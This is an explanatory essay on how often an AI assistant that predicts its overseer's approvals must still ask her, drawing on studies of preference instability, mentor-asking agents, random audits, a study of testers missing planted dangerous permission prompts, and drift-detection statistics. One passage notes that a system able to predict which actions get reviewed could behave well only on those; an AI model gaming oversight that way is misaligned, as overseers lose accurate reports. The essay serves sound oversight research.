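Serious illness puts unusual strain on people's preferences, and doctors need to know whether a wish recorded months ago still holds. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In ten studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Earlier reviews had found these wishes to be stable, but they relied on studies that surveyed patients only twice, a short time apart.

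Asking patients more often will turn up more changed answers even if their wishes stay the same. If a patient with a settled wish gives their usual answer 90% of the time, two interviews will record a change in 18% of cases, and seven interviews will record at least one in 52%. The studies in the review asked between two and seven times. Among the 15 studies of good quality, the share of patients who changed their answer rose on average by about seven percentage points with each additional interview, while the length of the study made no detectable difference. One would expect this pattern if answers fluctuate, although 15 studies are too few to be sure.

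However, Murali and colleagues found that patients' wishes changed with their health, emotional state and understanding of how ill they were, so the changes weren't only noise. Some of these changes may reverse when the patient feels better, but a doctor still has to respond to them. The review recommends preparing patients to make decisions when the time comes instead of relying on wishes they recorded earlier.

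Some preferences are much steadier than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports how frail older people rated the importance of six goals over 24 weeks. Their rating of extending life stayed the same in only 61% of cases, while ratings of the other five goals, including comfort and independence, were stable in at least 80%. An overseer's preferences may likewise be steadier about software than about travel, so developers need to repeat questions from each area to find out how consistent she is.

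## How often the overseer must still be asked

Lasting changes in an overseer's views are rare and often unannounced, so an AI system may learn of one only by asking. Several theoretical papers study how rarely an agent can ask a mentor (their word for the overseer) and still act well. In most of them, the agent asks less and less often, and in the long run hardly at all, which suits a mentor whose views don't change.

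### When Cohen and Hutter's agent asks

Cohen and Hutter define an agent with two sets of models. World-models predict what each action will lead to, including a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. Mentor-models predict which action the mentor would choose. The agent measures a plan by its value, which is the total reward it expects from the plan, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

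At each step t, the agent first works out Y_t, the value of its own best cautious plan. It keeps the most probable world-models until they cover a set share of its belief, such as 95%, and judges every plan by the world-model in which that plan does worst. Then it draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random, according to their current probabilities, and computes X_t, the value of letting that mentor act in that world. It lets the real mentor choose the action if

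X_t > Y_t + Z_t, or if Y_t = 0,

where Z_t is a fresh random number, for instance one drawn evenly from 0 to 2. Suppose the cautious plan has a value of 0.5 and the sampled mentor would earn 0.7. The agent asks if Z_t comes out below 0.2, which happens 10% of the time. The more the mentor might improve on the agent's plan, the more often the agent asks.

The probability of a mentor-model π after a history h is

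w(π | h) ∝ w(π) × ∏ π(a_k | h_k), taken over the steps k at which the agent asked.

Here w(π) is the model's starting probability, a_k is the action the mentor chose and h_k is the history before it. A mentor-model gains probability when it predicts the mentor's choices well. The product leaves out steps where the agent acted alone, so the agent's own actions are never counted as evidence of how the mentor acts.

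Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the chance that the agent asks its mentor falls to zero and the value of the agent's policy ends up at least as high as the mentor's. Both results describe the limit and give no number of steps for reaching it. They also concern reward, not agreement with the mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more often than the mentor does because the reward is higher.

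### A change that leaves no trace

Suppose an assistant with this update rule considers two models of Mara. In the first, she approves 95% of requests with a spoken quote, both before and after the fraud. In the second, she approves 95% before the fraud and only 5% afterwards. The assistant starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the first model. A thousand real answers from before the fraud don't change the odds, because both models predict them equally well. After the fraud, one refusal would cut the odds to about 5 to 1, and another would make the second model more likely than the first. But if the assistant has stopped asking about spoken quotes, the odds stay at 99 to 1 for as long as it runs.

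Cohen and Hutter's agent also sees a reward at every step, so if the mentor changed because the world did, the agent might detect the change from falling rewards. An overseer model usually has no such second signal. It predicts Mara's approval, which nobody records unless somebody asks for it.

The theory in Cohen and Hutter's paper allows for a mentor who changes. A policy can depend on the entire history, including how many steps have passed, so "allow spoken quotes until the fraud, then refuse them" counts as a single policy. The proofs do assume that the mentor's true policy is in the set of mentor-models the agent started with. If the designer included only steady mentors, that assumption fails on the day Mara changes. Including every policy a computer could carry out avoids this, but the starting probabilities then become the problem. If Mara changes because of a conversation the agent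 doesn't know about, the policy that fits her has to specify the step at which she changed. Specifying one step among 65,536 takes 16 binary digits, and a prior that halves a model's probability for each extra digit makes that policy 65,536 times less likely than the steady one. The agent would still catch up in the limit, but that guarantee is of little help to Mara.

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) study an agent closer to an overseer model, because it tries only to act as the mentor would. They note that a policy in their setting may change qualitatively over time. Their imitator keeps a group of leading mentor-models. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability. If one leading model gives approval a probability of 0.9 and refusal 0.1, and another gives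 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator approves with probability 0.6, refuses with 0.1 and asks with 0.3.

In a toy example, the imitator learned to recommend restaurants for a travel agency with three fussy clients. It consulted its mentor about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or roughly 4% of the times a client wanted a recommendation, and no client left. Every mentor-model in the example had fixed tastes.

The same rule can catch a change, at a price. Suppose the designers add one model for each of the next 1,000 days on which Mara might turn against spoken quotes, and give all of them equal weight. Each morning, one leading model predicts a refusal and the others predict approval, so the imitator asks about the day's first spoken quote. If she approves it, that day's model drops out and the next morning brings another. Cohen and colleagues describe a case of this kind, in which the agent can rule out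 wrong models only one at a time. Their theorem limits the sum of the cubes of all the asking probabilities to

|A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions, w is the starting probability of the true mentor-model and α sets how improbable a model can be and still count as leading. With two actions and both w and α at about 1/1,000, the limit is 48 trillion, so in practice it permits a question about every request. In an endless run, the starting probabilities of all possible dates must add up to no more than 1, so later dates get less and less. The imitator stops asking because it stops taking a late change seriously.

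### Later results on asking for help

More recent work has made the guarantees more practical while assuming more about the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider errors that nobody can repair. They prove that, in general, an agent whose questions become rare is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor could always have avoided one. The agent can safely ask less and less often only if the mentor's rule comes from a class simple enough to learn. Payoffs in their model can vary from one step to the next, but the mentor follows one fixed rule. A mentor who might change at any moment looks more like the general case than the learnable one, because past answers, however many, don't determine the next one.

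*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents whose actions affect the situations they later face. The agent asks when the present case is too far from every past case in which the mentor chose the action it is considering. It also asks at random with probability k/T, where T is the length of the run and k is a budget of questions. For cases described by n numbers, the paper sets the random rate at T^(−1/(2n+2)). With one number and a run of 10,000 steps, that is 10%. With five numbers and a million steps it is still 32%, so a run may have to be very long before random questions become rare.

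Within one run of known length, this random rate stays constant, so the agent would keep asking Mara questions after her views change. But the learning method requires a rule in its class that fits everything the mentor has said, and no fixed rule fits both her old approvals and her new refusals of the same request. Adding the date to each case's description would help a little, because old cases would become less similar to new ones as they aged, and the agent would ask about familiar requests again. However, Plaut and colleagues also assume that an action the mentor chose in one case is nearly as safe in a similar one. That assumption can fail if Mara adopts a new rule overnight, because Monday's cases would still be similar to Tuesday's.

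*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies Cohen and Hutter's design. Its agent treats a very large loss as possible, although the real rewards are never negative, so once it has learned to expect good rewards, it avoids anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls too low. It also hands over control at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for periods that slowly lengthen during the run. The chance of starting such a period is 10% at step 1,000, 1% at step one million, and 0.1% at step one billion.

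Mara's assistant handles 200 requests a day, so it will take almost 14 years to reach step one million, and asking at a 1% rate might be enough by then. An agent that makes a decision every five seconds reaches that step in 58 days. People change over time, however many decisions a system makes, so a schedule based on the number of decisions will reduce the rate of asking fastest for the busiest systems.

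| Agent | Mentors it allows | When it asks | Questions in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Any policy in the agent's starting set, including ones that depend on the history | When a sampled mentor would earn enough more than its own cautious plan | Probability falls to zero |
| Cohen and colleagues | The same | When its leading models of the mentor disagree | Probability falls to zero |
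| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | One fixed rule that looks only at the present case | At random, and in unfamiliar cases | Share is smaller the longer the run |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Trusted policies, including ones that depend on the history | At random, and when its predicted value is too low | Probability falls to zero |

The safety guarantees for Cohen and Hutter's agent and for Ebtekar and Cohen's agent both cover unprecedented actions. If the agent is cautious enough, it will not, or very probably will not, do something before the mentor has done it. Mara's old approvals are precedents for paying on a spoken quote, so the guarantees would help only if a short description, such as "on a spoken quote, after the report of the fraud", separated the new payments from the old. The agent would also need to have seen the report and be cautious enough to treat everything after it as new.

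### Confident and wrong

Most working systems ask the overseer when the model's prediction is uncertain. This is sensible if the overseer stays the same, because an answer on a close case improves the model more than another easy approval does.

A confidence threshold fails when Mara's standards change, as the spoken quotes showed. If the record holds 300 such requests that she approved and none that she refused, a standard estimate (add one to each count, then divide approvals by the total) puts the chance that she approves the next one at 301 in 302. Her new rule doesn't change that estimate, so a system that asks only when the estimate is below 90% never sends her one of these requests. It asks her only about requests near the edge of her old standards, where her answers always varied and a few extra refusals would look like noise.

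Doubt could still trigger questions if it grew with time. Developers could assume that each of Mara's rules has a 0.1% chance of changing on any given day. The chance that a rule has changed since her last real answer about it would then pass 5% after 52 days. A system that asks at that point would ask about each rule roughly seven times a year, indefinitely. Unlike the agents above, a learner that expects preferences to change becomes less certain when it hears nothing. But the developers have to guess the rate of change and decide in advance what the separate rules are. If they list "equipment" and "travel" as rules and Mara changes her mind about quotes, her answer about an airline ticket with a written quote will make the system more confident about travel, not quotes.

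### A minimum rate of random checks

The remedy is to choose some cases by chance, whatever the model's confidence, at a rate that never falls below a fixed minimum. If u(x) is the probability that the system would ask about case x because of its own doubt, the rule becomes

P(ask about x) = max(ε, u(x)),

with ε as the minimum. At 5%, Mara would get at least ten of her 200 daily requests. On average, one every two days would rest on a spoken quote. After she refused a few of those, the model's confidence about spoken quotes would drop, and its ordinary doubt would start sending her more.

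Christiano proposed random consultation in a more concrete version of his approval-directed agent. Most of the time, the system takes the action it has chosen. With a small probability, it instead describes the action to a human operator, who scores it from −1 to 1. He wanted the scores for training. The system learns to choose whatever would score best if the operator reviewed it, so it acts as though every action might be reviewed. Random consultation also works as a defense against an operator who changes, if the probability stays above zero, though Christiano did not present it that way. The system must not be able to predict which actions the operator will see, or it could learn to behave well only on those.

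Random checks also let developers estimate, without bias, how often the model and the overseer disagree. The disagreement rate among doubtful cases is a poor guide to the rate among the rest. When developers choose cases at random, they know each case's chance of selection and can weight the answers to match. If they check 2% of equipment requests and 10% of travel requests, each checked equipment request counts as 50 requests and each checked travel request as 10. The sample has to include requests that the assistant would refuse, since otherwise nobody would notice if Mara became more lenient.

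A minimum rate gives up the self-sufficiency proved in the theoretical papers, because the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of decisions. A 5% check also doesn't prevent harm by itself, because the other 95% of outdated approvals go ahead until someone notices the pattern. Where one wrong approval would be disastrous, the system has to ask every time.

### The limit of the overseer's attention

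If overseers could give real answers without effort, the minimum rate of asking could be 100%. Anthropic's tester study, from August 2026, suggests what happens when people get too many questions. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding task in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect.

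The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automatic classifier blocked 937, or 89%, and its rate didn't depend on how long the session had run. People also did poorly as a second check on the classifier, catching six of the 116 commands it missed.

These results call for some caution because the testers weren't protecting their own code and Anthropic was making the case for its classifier. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who reach 50 prompts may be the ones who click without reading. Still, the behavior of real users fits these results. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions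 started with permission checks switched off.

Careless approvals hide errors in an overseer model and, if used for training, reinforce them. Suppose Mara, on a busy day, refuses only 13.6% of the requests she would refuse if she read them. Ten random checks on spoken quotes would then produce one or two refusals, about as many as noise alone produced in the kidney study, so the outdated model would appear accurate. If the developers then trained the model on her answers, it would learn that she still accepts spoken quotes. Asking more questions can therefore make the evidence worse, so a minimum rate of questions should be low enough for her to read each request.

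### Asking so that the answer means something

The same users who approve nearly every permission prompt reject 39% of Claude's plans. Claude presents a plan once, before starting work, and the plan covers everything it intends to do, whereas a permission prompt interrupts the work to show one command. Users probably reject more plans partly because they pay more attention when the system asks at the right moment and shows them enough. But they may also reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem, or just to improve it, so the 39% rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan. A study could test this by planting a dangerous plan and recording whether users notice it.

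The contrast suggests keeping random checks separate from permission prompts. Mara could get her ten requests together, at a time she chooses, with the price, supplier and quote in front of her. The assistant should ask what she would decide without showing its prediction, because "Approve?" with a yes already filled in encourages her to approve by reflex. Cohen and colleagues mention an existing method that groups questions similarly. Once the system's estimated error rises above one threshold, the system keeps asking until the estimate falls below a second, lower threshold. It asks more questions in total but interrupts the person less often.

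Developers could also borrow the planted command to measure how closely Mara is reading. They would occasionally add an invented request that she would certainly refuse, and tell her that they do this. If she refuses 16 of 20, she is probably letting through about a fifth of what she would refuse with full attention, and the developers can allow for that when they read her other answers. If she refuses only three, they should send her fewer requests before they draw any conclusion about the model.

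### Weekly checks at Netflix

Netflix has tried a fixed schedule of human checks on a large system. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe language models that judge short messages telling viewers why the service recommends a title. In tests with members, the system produced hundreds of thousands of these a week, far too many for people to read. The judges predict whether human raters would pass each message under Netflix's written guidelines. Messages that fail go back for revision up to three times, and those that still fail are dropped.

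Every week, people rate about 300 messages, under 0.2% of the total. The sample has fixed shares of messages that passed at once, passed after revision and never passed, so that weeks are comparable and people check the judges' rejections as well as their approvals. It also oversamples new titles, where the judges are most likely to be wrong. At least three people rate each message, and the majority's verdict counts as correct.

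The raters' own disagreements determine how much error the judges may make. For each measure of accuracy, such as the share of bad messages that a judge rejects, Kong and colleagues score the judge and each rater against the majority. An alert follows if

judge's score < raters' average − 2 × raters' standard deviation.

The judge needs at least 86% if three raters score 90%, 94% and 98%, but only 70% if they score 80%, 90% and 100%. Lowering the threshold when raters disagree keeps a difficult week from setting off an alert, but it also lets a judge get much worse unnoticed when the raters are inconsistent. A standard deviation taken from three people is also unreliable. An alert starts a revision of the judge's instructions, which a person must approve before Netflix uses them. No alerts occurred in the five-week test. The system has only been run in experiments lasting months, so nobody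 yet knows how well the schedule works for slower changes.

Mara's developers couldn't copy the schedule directly. Detecting a change depends much more on the number of answers than on their share of the total, and at 0.2% she would see only one request every two or three days. There is also no panel to outvote her when she makes a mistake, so the developers would have to base the allowance for noise on how often she contradicts herself on repeated requests.

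The raters at Netflix found several problems that did not show up in the scores. Some messages compared two stand-up specials with the same tags but very different cultural settings. Others met every requirement but read oddly. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's writers revise the guidelines that both the raters and the judges follow. Similarly, someone reading Mara's refusals might notice that none of the requests had a written quote, even though the overall rate of disagreement looked normal.

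## How many fresh answers it takes to notice a change

Random checks on 5% of requests give Mara's developers about ten real answers a day to compare with the assistant's predictions. Before the fraud, about 95% agreed, so a single disagreement means little. Any 17 answers already had a 58% chance of including at least one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) addresses an easier problem. It proposes auditing whether researchers still understand the work that AI systems do for them, and calculates how many audits it takes to see at least one failure. If a quarter of audits would fail, 17 of them have a 99% chance of including a failure. Mara's developers need more answers because some disagreements were already happening, and they have to detect an increase.

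### The sample-size formula

The developers first choose what error rates they will accept. Suppose they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, meaning a report of a change when nothing has changed, and want a 90% chance of noticing if Mara's rate of agreement with the model falls from p₀ to p₁. They will collect n answers, calculate the share that agree with the model, and raise an alarm if that share is below a cutoff c.

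If nothing has changed, that share varies around p₀ with a standard deviation of √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n). On a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average, so the cutoff should be

c = p₀ − z_a × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n), with z_a = 1.645.

If agreement has fallen, the share varies around p₁ instead. For 90% of results to lie below the cutoff, it must be 1.282 standard deviations above p₁:

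c = p₁ + z_b × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n), with z_b = 1.282.

Both equations describe the same cutoff, so the developers can set them equal and solve for n:

n = ((z_a × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_b × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

*Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the same formula for defective products. In its example, a manager whose production line has a 10% defect rate has to test 102 items to notice a rise to 20%.

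For a fall in Mara's agreement from 95% to 85%, the top of the fraction is 1.645 × 0.218 + 1.282 × 0.357, or 0.816. Dividing by 0.10 and squaring gives 66.6, so the developers need 67 answers. The cutoff is 90.6%, so seven disagreements out of 67 raise the alarm. The bell curve is only an approximation for counts like these, but it works well here, since exact probabilities give a false-alarm rate just under 5% and an 89% chance of noticing the fall. NIST also gives a correction that adds 1/(p₀ − p₁) to the number of answers needed, which would raise it from 67 to 77.

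The size of the fall matters most, because the formula squares it. Noticing a fall from 95% to 93% takes about 1,175 answers. Mara's rule about quotes lowered agreement from 95% to about 90%, and noticing that fall takes 221 answers. If an overseer contradicts herself more often, so that agreement starts at 85%, noticing a ten-point fall takes about 131 answers, nearly twice as many as a ten-point fall from 95%. A random sample of 300, the size of the weekly sample Kong and colleagues describe, is enough to detect a fall of about four points from 95%.

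*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found the same difficulty in a large collection of votes on which of two language models gave the better reply. If the first 50 votes on a pair of models split more evenly than 60 to 40, the pair was still too close to call after more than 200.

A test that raises no alarm is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. In another NIST example, a factory that used to produce at most 10% defective wafers finds 26 defective wafers in a sample of 200, or 13%. That is 1.41 standard deviations above 10%, and an alarm requires 1.645. But a test of 200 wafers would miss a real rise from 10% to 13% more than half the time. Detecting that rise 90% of the time takes about 950 wafers.

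The formula also assumes that the developers know p₀ exactly. If they estimated it from 200 old answers held out of the training data, they would need about 85 fresh answers instead of 67. The formula also tests for any fall, rather than only a fall larger than the margin in the definition of a stale model. Dolin and colleagues build such a margin into their test for medical models. With a margin of three points, Mara's developers must distinguish 85% from 92% instead of 95%, which takes 167 answers.

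### Narrow changes

Suppose spoken quotes make up 2% of requests, or four a day, and agreement on them falls from 95% to 50%. Overall agreement then falls from 95% to 94.1%. Detecting that drop with a random sample of all requests would take about 5,400 answers.

Seven answers are enough if all of them concern spoken quotes. The formula gives five, or about seven with the correction, and exact probabilities confirm seven. The developers raise an alarm if two or more of the seven answers disagree with the model. They would do so 4.4% of the time when nothing has changed and 94% of the time after the fall.

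*A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) tested four common methods of detecting change on simulated loan decisions. Each run had 200 batches of 1,000 cases, each case with its correct answer, and in half of the runs the rule for approving loans gradually changed for one group of applicants. The methods were nearly perfect when the group made up about 10% of cases or more, but none did well with much smaller groups. In the paper's illustration, a change affecting 2% of cases reduced the model's accuracy on those cases to zero but its overall accuracy by only about 2%. At ten answers a day, Mara would need more than 50 years to give as many answers as one run contained. By the formula, a few thousand answers should be enough to reveal a two-point fall, so the failures probably also reflect how these methods set their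 thresholds.

Sampling within a category works only if the developers guess the right category before they know what has changed. If they have sorted requests into equipment, travel, software and repairs, spoken quotes will appear in all four, and seven answers about travel will probably include none. With a longer list of 50 categories, seven answers from each would total 350, far fewer than 5,400, but 50 tests with a 4.4% false-alarm rate will produce about two false alarms per round. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the developers could take 14 answers from each category, 700 in total, and require five disagreements before raising an alarm. This would still work only if the list included the right category.

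Software can search for the category instead. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) describes a method that finds relevant groups and tracks the model's performance on each over time. Dolin and colleagues define the goal as finding the group, above a minimum size, whose performance fell most, and list this as an open problem. A search through hundreds of groups will always turn up one that looks bad by chance, so the developers should treat the result as a guess and test it on new answers. If the search suggests spoken quotes, seven more requests of that kind would be enough to test that. The search can't find this category until Mara has answered a few such requests.

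### Days of delay and wrong decisions

The number of answers determines how long an outdated model stays in use. If N requests arrive each day and the overseer checks a share ε of them, then

days to collect the answers = n / (ε × N)

extra wrong decisions in that time = (p₀ − p₁) × n / ε

With 200 requests a day and 5% of them checked, collecting 67 answers takes about a week. About 1,340 requests arrive in that time, and the assistant gets 134 more of them wrong than it would have before the ten-point fall. If Mara's own answer decides each request she checks, the number is about 127. The second formula doesn't contain N because in a busier office the assistant makes more mistakes each day but also collects answers faster.

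| Change in agreement | Answers needed | Days | Extra wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 67 | 7 | 134 |
| 95% to 90%, as with Mara's rule | 221 | 22 | 221 |
| 95% to 93% | 1,175 | 118 | 470 |
| 85% to 75% | 131 | 13 | 262 |
| 95% to 50% on 2% of requests, all checks counted together | 5,400 | 540 | 970 |
| The same change, with checks on that 2% counted separately | 7 | 35 | 63 |

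Smaller changes do less harm each day but more in total before anyone notices them. The last two rows use the same random checks and require no extra effort from Mara. They differ only in that, for the last row, the developers recorded which requests relied on a spoken quote and looked at those separately.

Checking a larger share of requests shortens the delay in proportion, so doubling ε halves both the days of delay and the number of wrong decisions. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies that release changes to language-model products based on test scores and audit only some releases with live experiments. Its guarantees hold at any audit rate above zero, and a higher rate mainly speeds up detection. In a simulation where the test scores stopped reflecting real results, auditing 40% of releases caught the problem in 96% of runs, typically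 3.5 rounds after it began. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) measured delay under a fixed budget of answers. The target was to recover within ten batches of each change in at least 90% of simulated streams. With 100 answers, recovery was slow after two of the three changes. With 160, it came close to the target but still missed it after the last change.

The delays in the table assume that the developers start a new batch of answers on the day Mara changes. If a batch of 67 is already half full, her older answers dilute the evidence, and the alarm may not go off until the next batch. Weekly batches with a 5% false-alarm rate also produce two or three false alarms a year. Testing after every answer would shorten the delay, but doing so with this formula would cause many more false alarms.

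Slow collection also means that the first answers may be out of date by the time the last ones arrive. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) modeled this problem for systems that approve transactions automatically. It set a limit of 0.1% on wrong approvals and counted how many combinations of audit rate, delay and other settings could provide enough recent evidence, assuming the audits found no errors. Only 2.1% of the combinations worked when the error rate could drift by 5% of the limit in each period, and none worked when it could drift by 10%. Similarly, 1,175 answers collected from Mara over four months may average together two or three versions of her standards.

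### Asking old questions again

The developers can also show Mara old requests and compare her answers with the ones on file. Perhaps only four spoken quotes arrive in a day, but the file could hold hundreds, so she could judge 20 in one sitting. A difference in her answers can't come from a change in the mix of requests, because the requests are the same, or from errors in the overseer model, because the comparison doesn't use it.

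*Who Drifted* (2026) applies this idea to language models that grade other systems. The grader repeatedly scores a fixed set of items, which helps show whether the grader or the system has changed. When the researchers artificially shifted the grader's scores, the method detected the shift in nearly every run, after a median of 98 to 128 items.

Noise will change some of Mara's answers too. If she gives her usual answer 95% of the time, she matches her own earlier answers 90.5% of the time, so nine or ten of 100 old requests will get a different answer by chance. The developers therefore have to compare the number of changed answers with the number expected by chance, and use 90.5% as p₀ in the formula.

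This makes repeated questions an inefficient test when the model is good. Suppose Mara reverses her usual answer on a tenth of all requests. If the model had always predicted her usual answer, its agreement with her would fall from 95% to 86%, and noticing that drop would take 80 fresh answers. Her agreement with her own old answers would fall from 90.5% to 82.4%, and noticing that would take 144, because noise affects both answers in each pair. If the model had matched only 80% of her answers before the change, its agreement would fall to 74%. Noticing that drop would take 414 fresh answers, while repeated questions would still take 144.

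The choice of which old requests to repeat can make Mara seem to have changed when she hasn't. Suppose the developers search the file for spoken quotes that she unexpectedly refused, and ask her about those again. If her usual answer was yes, she will now approve about 95% of them and seem much more lenient. Choosing at random from all the old requests avoids this. Noise then produces about as many flips from yes to no as from no to yes, while a new rule makes most flips go in one direction.

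McNemar's test, a standard test for paired answers, relies on this balance. It ignores the answers that stayed the same and gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if each flip were equally likely to go either way. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* applied it to its two annotators' repeated labels and found that neither annotator leaned significantly in one direction. One annotator flipped only two labels, both in the same direction, which gave p = 0.5. Even a test that looks for change in only one direction needs at least five flips, all in that direction, to bring the probability below 5%.

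As in the kidney study, the ordinary flip rate is higher on harder questions. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored 250 texts a second time. Their scores changed most on the texts they had disagreed about. Scores also changed on texts where they had agreed, but mostly by no more than 25 points. Mara's baseline should therefore come from repeating questions of the same kind within a short period, before her views have time to change.

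Some of the Estonian flips weren't noise. In the second round, the two people agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with their own first scores, which would be unlikely if each had only varied at random around a fixed standard. They may have come to understand the task better. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) considers this possibility for people who labeled techniques of social influence in texts before and after a long annotation project. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.44 (0.51 for experts and 0.39 for others), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. As the study points out, perfect consistency would have ruled out any improvement. If developers measure Mara's flip rate while she is still learning the job, it could therefore be too high, which would hide later changes.

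### Using predictions to save real answers

Predictions cost almost nothing, so researchers have looked for ways to use them to stretch a small number of human answers. A common method estimates an average in two steps:

estimate = average prediction over many cases + average of (real answer − prediction) over the cases a person answered

The second part corrects the predictor's errors, so the estimate is right on average even if the predictor is poor. How many answers the method saves depends on R², the share of the variation in the real answers that the predictions account for. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows that as the number of predictions grows, a study that would have needed n* human answers needs only about

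n* × (1 − R²).

If a study needs 200 human answers and R² is 0.70, then using 2,000 predictions reduces the number of human answers needed to 65. With 400 predictions, the study needs 100 human answers.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026) found in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that predictions reduced the number of labels needed by widely varying amounts in medical data. Predictions with an R² of 0.98 cut the number of labeled pancreas cells needed from 785 to 306. For images of skin lesions, of which only 1.8% showed melanoma, the best predictor cut the number of labels needed from 1,334 to 1,296. Its R² was below 0.05, although it was reasonably good at ranking the images by risk. Disagreements between Mara and her assistant are also rare, so predicting which requests will produce one is a similar task.

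This method could help Mara's developers estimate how many requests she would approve. But to find out whether the overseer model is out of date, they need to estimate how often her answers match the model's, and the model predicts a match for every request. A constant prediction explains none of the variation in whether her answers match, so R² is zero and the developers still need all 67 answers.

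They could use the model's confidence instead, since that varies from request to request. Zhang and colleagues tried this with an image classifier as its pictures became noisier. Their monitor, which used the classifier's confidence, raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 790 for a monitor that used only the real labels. Noise can lower a classifier's confidence, but Mara's new rule doesn't lower her assistant's confidence about spoken quotes, so using it would help even less.

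A second predictor, used to judge the first, can save more real answers, within limits. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased method of this kind can save more than half of the real answers, which would reduce 67 to 34 at best. Their experiments with language models mostly found smaller savings. They also showed that a judge can agree with the real answers at any rate below 100% and still save nothing, because the saving depends on whether the judge can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

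Zhang and colleagues also tested separate predictors on a language model that answered questions, with one real answer and 15 predicted ones at each step. The error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 530 without predictions, about 500 with them, and about 450 with the strongest predictor, which had information the monitored model lacked. A second model of Mara trained on the same old answers would also predict that she accepts spoken quotes. One given her announcement about written quotes could be much more useful, but then the developers should probably replace the first model with it.

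Planning around past accuracy is risky for the same reason. Kim warns that if a pilot study overestimates R², the main study will collect too few human answers. A change in the overseer causes the same error. Suppose the developers plan for an R² of 0.70 and collect 65 answers with 2,000 predictions, but Mara's change has reduced R² to 0.30. Their estimate is as precise as one from 92 real answers, instead of the 200 they planned for.

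Kim also recommends asking for fewer human answers where the predictor is more reliable. With two groups of 500 cases and R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, the design that needs the fewest answers takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. But in Kim's examples this approach needs at most about 13% fewer answers than an even split, and the reduction comes from checking less in the areas where everyone trusts the model, which would have included spoken quotes before the fraud.

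The test in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) can gain power from a fairly small number of unanswered cases, even when the predictions for them are inaccurate. But to use it to detect a change in how Mara judges a given request, the developers have to make an extra assumption, that the mix of requests has stayed the same. In conference season, a rise in travel requests could trigger the test even if Mara's judgment hadn't changed.

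## Tests that can be checked after every answer

A test based on 67 answers can be checked only once, after the last answer has arrived. Suppose Mara's developers keep the rule of seven disagreements in 67, but apply it to her latest 67 answers each time she gives a new one. If she gives ten answers a day and nothing has changed, the count will rise from six to seven, causing a false alarm, about 11 times a year, compared with two or three times a year with weekly batches. Each check has a false-alarm rate of just under 5%, but there are now 3,650 checks a year. Pooling all her answers since the start doesn't help, because random variation will eventually push the total past any fixed number of standard deviations.

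Yitao Li measured the effect in *Who Drifted*, a study of monitors for a language model that scores another AI system's output. One monitor was a z-test, the kind of bell-curve test behind the sample-size formula, repeated at the 5% level on a rolling window after every new score. Li describes this as the industry default. It raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams on the first dataset and 67% on a second. In the 60 runs on the first dataset where the scoring model did change, the test always raised an alarm, but in 16 the alarm came before the change.

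### A bet that agreement has fallen

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from 1945, fixes how strong the evidence must be and lets the number of answers vary. For each answer, the developers divide its probability if agreement has fallen to 85% by its probability if agreement is still 95%:

disagreement: 0.15 / 0.05 = 3

agreement: 0.85 / 0.95 ≈ 0.895

Sequential tests multiply these ratios together as the answers arrive. A product above an upper limit indicates that agreement has fallen, and a product below a lower limit indicates that it hasn't. For the error rates of the 67-answer test (a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall), the limits are about 18 and 0.105. By Wald's approximations, the sequential test then needs an average of about 34 answers if agreement has fallen and 39 if it hasn't. These averages are below 67 because the test stops early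 when the evidence is clear.

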